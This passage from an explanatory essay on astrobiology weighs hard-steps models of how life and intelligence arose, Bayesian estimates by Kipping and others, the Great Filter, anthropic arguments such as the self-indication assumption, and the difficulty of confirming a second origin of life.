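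The choice of prior has a large effect on the result. If life starts at once, so that only intelligence is uncertain, and Kipping's window of 5.304 Gyr applies, a uniform prior on f gives a posterior probability of about 99% that intelligence arises in more than 1% of reruns. With Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' prior, the probability is about 23%. Lowering their cap from 10¹⁰ to 1,000 Gyr raises it to nearly 90%. The difference in priors accounts for most of the gap between their result and Kipping's, and treating life as a second uncertain transition accounts for most of the rest.

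Neither prior is neutral about extreme rarity. Kipping's Jeffreys prior gives a probability of less than one in a million that f is below one in a trillion, so it nearly rules out in advance that intelligence is too improbable to arise twice in a galaxy. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' two-transition model, 60 to 75% of the posterior lies below one in a trillion. They defend their long tail by pointing to searches through enormous numbers of combinations. A protein with 300 units could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, and finding a particular one at random would take far longer than the age of the universe. Modern proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected ones that do, but there was no such selection before life began. The example makes very long waits conceivable, but it doesn't show that the steps on Earth required such a blind search. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also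 concede that any cap, including theirs, is open to dispute.

They also tested how much their result depends on exact dates. When they allowed for life taking 0 to 0.9 Gyr to appear and eukaryotes a further 0.8 to 2.8 Gyr, the posterior probability that the chance of reaching eukaryotes exceeds 1% rose from 4% to 16%. Even evidence of eukaryotes from 3 Gya would leave expected waits of over 1,000 Gyr possible. But evidence that life began within 5 million years of the first habitable conditions would rule out extremely rare abiogenesis.

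### Whether the environment set the pace

All these models explain the long delays as waits for unlikely events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose instead that each transition was probable once the environment allowed it, and that the environment changed slowly. The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Eukaryotes probably needed up to 0.4% of today's oxygen level, while humans need more than 50%, which Earth has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years. Researchers still dispute whether a lack of oxygen also held back the first animals.

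If this is right, humans did not arrive late, because a window that opened 0.4 Gya and closes 0.9 Gyr from now is only about 30% over. Using this window in the simple calculation above lowers the Bayes factor for slow intelligence from 1.39 to 0.89, so the dates would very slightly favour intelligence being common. The 3:2 preference depends on measuring the time to intelligence from the origin of life, as Kipping's model does by treating the evolution of intelligence as a single stage.

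Mills and colleagues also question whether the proposed hard steps happened only once. Similar lineages may have died out without leaving recognizable fossils, or the first to succeed may have taken the available niches and kept later ones from developing. They cite the photosynthetic organelles of algae and plants, whose ancestors acquired them by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would be able to tell they had existed. It is harder to judge whether human-like intelligence could evolve more than once. Mills and colleagues find its ingredients, such as tool use and problem-solving, in many animals, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues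 cite work by Lineweaver that found no tendency in the fossil record for evolution to converge on human-like intelligence.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the environmental explanation. They set the rate for land vertebrates to zero until oxygen rose about 0.8 Gya, and the rate for intelligence to zero until land vertebrates appeared 0.34 Gya. Fast rates became considerably more probable, but over 60% of the posterior still fell on rates that give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance. This is a weaker reply to the environmental explanation than it looks, because the test kept the prior's cap of 10¹⁰ Gyr, and the dates cannot rule out the very slow rates it allows, whatever the start date. The test shows that the oxygen explanation does not exclude rare intelligence, but Mills and colleagues do not claim that it does. They present their model as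 a testable alternative and say that they have not falsified hard steps.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that any one transition might have waited for the right conditions. But he asks why the major transitions are spaced roughly evenly and why the time left on Earth is similar to the gaps between them, both of which Carter's model predicts. For the five most popular candidates, Mills and colleagues found an average gap of 0.84 Gyr with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 Gyr. This is more regular than hard steps should be, since Hanson calculated in 1998 that the standard deviation should be at least 76% of the average, or about 0.64 Gyr here. With so few gaps, the mismatch could be chance, but some of the regularity may also come from how people chose the candidates, since even spacing has been one of the proposed criteria for a hard step.

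Random setbacks would disturb the pattern further. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extended Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a transition, and found that unlikely steps can then happen faster. A short gap, including the one before life began, would therefore no longer show that a step was easy.

The environmental model also has a gap, because the rise of oxygen needs an explanation too. Carter suggested in 2007 that it was a hard step or the direct result of one. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen may have needed only time to build up, but they accept that if the build-up was improbable, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Telescope observations might distinguish these possibilities. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets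 if neither the biology nor the geology was improbable, and rare if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step.

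## The Great Filter, and whether our existence is itself evidence

How easily life and intelligence arise also bears on humanity's future. The economist Robin Hanson made the connection in the 1998 essay that contains the example of the locks. He argues that life on Earth spreads into every niche it can use, and that a few colonists are enough to settle a new one even if everyone else stays at home. He therefore expects some of our descendants to settle other planets and then other stars once they can. No known physics rules this out, and Hanson gives them a better than one in a thousand chance of beginning, within a million years, a lasting expansion at close to the speed of light.

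Such an expansion would be hard to miss. Colonists would use the matter and energy they found, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors, which would change the starlight. Yet astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies they see by lifeless processes. Hanson infers that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced such an expansion.

Hanson lists nine stages leading to a civilization that spreads through space: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our own stage, and the expansion itself. At least one step must be far more improbable than it looks, and he calls this obstacle the Great Filter. We have already been lucky if it lies behind us, but if it lies ahead, something stops nearly every civilization at our stage from spreading.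 The easier the past steps were, the more of the filter remains ahead.

The premise about colonization is the most open to doubt, since it assumes that life will spread between stars as it has spread on Earth, across distances no organism has crossed. Hanson replies that staying at home explains the silence only if nearly every group in nearly every civilization stays. He grants that interstellar travel may be impossible in practice, in which case humanity could still survive for a long time around the Sun.

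In a 2008 essay for Technology Review, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find no life on Mars. A second origin of life so nearby would suggest that life begins easily, which would leave fewer steps in our past that could be the filter. Only a permanent obstacle counts as a filter. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) gives Rome's fall to the Goths in 410 as an example of a temporary setback. Europe took about a thousand years to recover, which is brief for a civilization that might last millions. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, extends Bostrom's concern from microbes to anything short of a civilization visible on astronomical scales.

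### What Kipping's results do to the filter

If life starts quickly, its origin is a poor candidate for the filter, and later steps, including those still to come, become stronger candidates. If intelligence is rare, at least part of the filter is behind us. As Live Science reported in *An astronomer calculated that Earth's intelligent life is probably 'rare.'*, Kipping's 2020 paper does not address whether civilizations survive or destroy themselves.

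A toy calculation, which is not Kipping's, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose there is exactly one filter, equally likely to lie at the origin of life, at the evolution of intelligence or in our future. Life is easy in the last two cases, so the factor of 13 for quick life multiplies both. If we also treat the 3:2 result as a factor for rare intelligence, it multiplies the second case by a further 1.5.

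| Where the filter lies | At the start | After the factor of 13 | After the factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 33% | 4% | 3% |
| Evolution of intelligence | 33% | 48% | 58% |
| Our future | 33% | 48% | 39% |

With the microfossils' factor of 2.8 instead of 13, the chance of a future filter is 42% after counting life's early start and 35% after also counting intelligence's late arrival. Complete certainty that life starts quickly would make these 50% and 40%, so better dates for early life could not change the result much. The 3:2 odds are a loose fit, because they compare very slow intelligence with an average over all rates. A fuller calculation compares how probable the dates are in each of the three cases. If life starts at once unless it is the filter, and intelligence has a uniform prior on f unless it is the filter, this calculation gives a future filter a chance of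 about 41%.

The starting probabilities matter more. Someone who began 98% sure that the origin of life is the filter, and gave each alternative 1%, would end up assigning a probability of only about 10% to a future filter.

The filter may also consist of many steps. Hanson suggested eleven: finding the right planet, nine hard biological steps, and surviving our present stage. If one candidate in a hundred gets through each step on average, one in 10²² gets through them all, which is enough to explain the silence. If the origin of life turns out to be easy, the other ten steps must produce the same overall odds, so each lets through an average of one in 160 instead of one in 100. If our future is an average step, our chance of getting through it, already low at 1%, falls only to about 0.6%.

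The dates also can't show that a past step was improbable enough to account for the filter. If intelligence arises in 1% of reruns, that step accounts for only two of those 22 factors of ten. Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, but this was a judgement about which steps people understand least.

### From Earth to other planets

Both of Kipping's results concern reruns of Earth's history, but the Great Filter concerns the whole universe. In his 2025 paper, Kipping warned that a quick origin of life on planets like Earth does not mean life is common, because Earth's conditions could be incredibly rare. Will Farr, an astrophysicist at Stony Brook University, told Live Science that anyone who wants to generalize to aliens must do "a lot of work that's not done in the paper". Farr thought Kipping had good reason to avoid that work, which would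 involve many subjective assumptions.

If planets with Earth's conditions are rare, part of the filter lies at the first stage on Hanson's list, before life begins. When the toy calculation includes this as a fourth possibility and starts each at 25%, the chance of a future filter rises to 33% with the factor of 13 and to 28% with the factor of 1.5. Quick abiogenesis is therefore weaker evidence of danger ahead if nobody knows how common Earth's conditions are.

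Red dwarfs make the step harder still. They are smaller and much more common than stars like the Sun, and they last about a trillion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that if red dwarfs' planets were as suitable as Earth, the extra time would make the full chain of transitions 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as likely there. Nearly all observers would then orbit red dwarfs. Since we don't, the team predicts that something makes those planets less suitable by a factor of more than 10,000. Brewer and colleagues think our orbiting a different kind of star counts only against red dwarfs hosting a large majority of life, and that they could still host about as much as stars like the Sun.

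### Whether existing is evidence

These arguments treat our location as evidence. Carter argued in 1983 that we can learn almost nothing about how easily life begins from the more basic fact that we exist. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life began, so the observation is certain however rare life is, and it doesn't change the prior odds. Kipping's model makes the same assumption.

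The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rival rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses under which more observers exist. If two possible universes start out equally probable, and one contains 10 civilizations while the other contains 10 billion, SIA makes the second a billion times as probable as the first.

SIA cancels the correction for selection. In the earlier example where life had to begin within the first 1 Gyr, that correction cut the Bayes factor for a fast origin from 184 to 1.8. SIA multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by the chance that life begins in time, which is 99% if the origin is fast and 1% if it is slow. This brings the factor back to 184.

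Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that SIA reverses their conclusion too. It rules out extremely slow rates and leaves a high probability of rates that reliably lead to intelligence. They did not adopt SIA, because it has strange consequences elsewhere. It makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical observations. It would also favour a theory that every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes", since the number of observers would outweigh the theory's implausibility.

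SIA also makes the future look worse. Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* that it places the filter after our own stage. Her example has three equally likely worlds that differ only in where the filter is. Each world has three planets, one of which gets through all three stages of development, and humanity is at the middle stage.

- If the filter comes before the first stage, only that planet develops, and it passes through three stages.
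- If the filter comes between the first and second stages, all three planets reach the first, which makes five stages reached in total.
- If the filter comes after the middle stage, all three planets reach the first two, which makes seven.

SIA therefore weights the worlds 3:5:7. But humanity is at the middle stage, which one planet reaches in each of the first two worlds and three planets reach in the last, so the odds become 1:1:3 and the chance of a future filter rises from 33% to 60%. With a realistic number of planets, vastly more than three would reach our stage in the last world, and a future filter would be almost certain. Kipping's factors of 13 and 1.5 would then hardly matter. But anyone who takes this warning seriously also has to accept the extra weight SIA gives to crowded universes.

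### Life on Earth as old evidence

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, challenged Carter on different grounds. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times and gets three heads. Once the result is known, one could treat it as certain under either hypothesis, that the coin is fair or that it has two heads, which would make it useless as evidence. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Whitmire adopts the remedy of asking how probable the result was beforehand, which was 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. Life was likewise more likely to begin on the young Earth if abiogenesis is easy than if it is hard, so Whitmire concludes that life's existence favours easy abiogenesis.

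Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, corrected the first paper's treatment of the priors and quantified the evidence. He applies Carter's argument about unrelated timescales to the time life takes to begin, which depends mainly on chemistry, and the time a planet stays habitable, which depends mainly on its star. One should be much longer than the other. As a check, he compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the length of a year. Only 38, or 1.3%, were within a factor of ten of a year. If abiogenesis usually takes much less time than a planet has, life is almost certain to begin. If it usually takes much more, Whitmire puts the chance below one in ten. This gives a Bayes factor above 10 in favor of rapid abiogenesis, so someone who started at even odds would be over 91% confident that life begins quickly.

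That factor comes from defining a "hard" process as one that typically takes ten times as long as the habitable period, which gives it about a 10% chance of finishing within that period. If "hard" meant a trillion times as long, the same argument would give a factor of about a trillion. Our existence alone would then convince almost anyone that life isn't extremely rare, without any geological dates.

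Whitmire's calculation treats Earth as if someone had picked it out in advance. Someone watching coin tosses sees every result, but observers can exist only on planets where life began. Given enough planets, life will arise somewhere even if it is unlikely to start on any one of them. Its descendants could then repeat Whitmire's calculation and wrongly conclude that life starts easily.

Whitmire's closest analogy is a person's own conception. If a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and both situations were equally likely beforehand, a person can be 99% sure that their parents did not use it. This works because the world contains both kinds of couple, and most people are born to those who did not use contraception. Abiogenesis is assumed to be either easy on all Earth-like planets or hard on all of them, so there is no such mixture.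 Whitmire also gives a version in which conception is either easy or hard for everybody, but Carter and the supporters of SIA disagree about whether one's existence is evidence in that case.

### One likelihood for the dates and our existence

Brewer and colleagues do not discuss Whitmire, but their theory shows when his conclusion would hold. They imagine an observer, Alice, with a particular set of memories. Her evidence has two parts: that someone with exactly those memories exists, and that she is the one selected at random from all observers. On its own, the first part favours crowded universes, which offer more chances for an Alice to arise. If she started with a log-uniform prior, it would make her 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. The second part cancels this preference, because her chance of being selected falls as the number of observers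 rises. What remains is the probability that any observer arises anywhere,

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

where p is the chance that a suitable planet produces observers and N is the number of such planets. If N is 1, this is just p, and Alice's existence counts as heavily as Whitmire supposes. If N is a million, it is close to 1 for any p well above one in a million. Our existence therefore counts only against values of p well below 1/N. In a universe with a great many suitable planets, that leaves room for nearly all of Hanson's filter to be behind us.

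They then add the date of life's origin, t_L, and the present time, t_now, both measured from when Earth became habitable. In their model, which has no separate stage for intelligence, the likelihood is proportional to the product of three factors:

- 1 − exp(−Nλ_L T), for the existence of any observers at all;
- [1 − exp(−λ_L t_now)] / [1 − exp(−λ_L T)], for the present time;
- λ_L exp(−λ_L t_L) / [1 − exp(−λ_L t_now)], for the date of life's origin.

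The third factor is Brewer's likelihood from 2008, and the last two together are a simplified version of Kipping's. The two earlier analyses are therefore compatible and differ only in which facts they count as new evidence. As λ_L falls, the product of the last two factors levels off at 1/T, while the first factor stays close to 1 until λ_L approaches 1/(NT). For an illustrative million planets and a window of 10 Gyr, that threshold is 10⁻⁷ per Gyr. The real number of planets is probably much larger, which would make the threshold even lower. Very low values of λ_L are therefore not ruled out.

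The derivation assumes that a planet has the same number of observers no matter when life began there, which Brewer and colleagues admit may be unrealistic. If an early start leads to more observers, as Spiegel and Turner suggested, life's early start on Earth is even weaker evidence.

### A second origin of life

Dates from Earth can't settle whether Carter's view or SIA is right, but finding a second, independent origin of life would make the dispute much less important. Spiegel and Turner point out that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but we didn't have to find ourselves in a galaxy with life on another planet, or on a planet where life began twice.

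They worked through the case of Mars, assuming that it had the same rate of abiogenesis as Earth and that life began there within 0.5 Gyr of the first suitable conditions. This multiplies the likelihood from Earth by

1 − exp(−0.5λ_L).

The likelihood factor for life on Mars needs no denominator to correct for selection, because we could have existed without life there. The factor therefore falls to zero as the rate of abiogenesis does. With the optimistic dates for Earth and a log-uniform prior from 0.001 to 1,000 per Gyr, finding life on Mars would lower the chance that the rate is below 1 per Gyr from about 9% to about 1%. The chance would stay at 1% even if the prior's lower limit were 10⁻²², compared with 38% using the evidence from Earth alone.

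Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly found that a second instance of an evolutionary transition rules out extremely long expected waits for it. Multicellular life originated more than 40 times, so that step was not astronomically rare. Finding a branch of life on Earth unrelated to LUCA would show the same about abiogenesis, but it would leave the later steps as uncertain as before. The second origin must also be independent. If rocks carried life between Earth and Mars, finding it on both planets would add little evidence.

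In the toy calculation, proof of a second origin of life would raise the chance of a future filter to 50%, or 40% with the factor of 1.5. Someone who started with equal thirds and accepts the LUCA date is already almost at those figures. The person who was 98% sure that the origin of life was the filter would move to them from about 10%. Bostrom's bad news would therefore mostly change the estimates of people who think life is rare.

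Proving it could be difficult. In 2020, for instance, researchers proposed the gas phosphine as a sign of life with no known lifeless source on rocky planets, and others later found several possible sources. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, examined what such unknown sources do to a survey of distant planets. Suppose that a fraction a of the planets show a signature because of life, that lifeless processes produce it with probability c, and that the telescope never makes a mistake. The chance that a planet shows the signature is then

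1 − (1 − a)(1 − c).

Swapping a and c changes nothing, so the count of positive results cannot show which cause is responsible. With uniform priors on both, if all N planets show the signature, the Bayes factor for life is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1). The planned Habitable Worlds Observatory might survey about 25 planets, which would give a Bayes factor of at most 3.9. A factor of 10 would require 12,366 planets, all positive, and two other priors that Kipping tried raise that number to tens of trillions.

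These huge numbers assume that a lifeless process might produce the signature on nearly every planet. If c cannot exceed 90%, 14 positive planets out of 14 are enough, and if the limit is 99%, it takes 83 out of 83. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify such a limit for processes nobody has thought of.

His workaround is to compare two groups of planets, with life more common in one group but lifeless processes equally likely to produce the signature in both. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible pairs of counts would be strong evidence for life, and in most of those pairs the counts differ by at least seven. That is 24% of the possible outcomes, not a 24% chance of success. Suitable groups would also be hard to find, because planets that differ in how well they suit life probably differ in their chemistry too. On Mars, scientists can at least test the material directly,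 but they would still have to show that any life there did not share an origin with ours.
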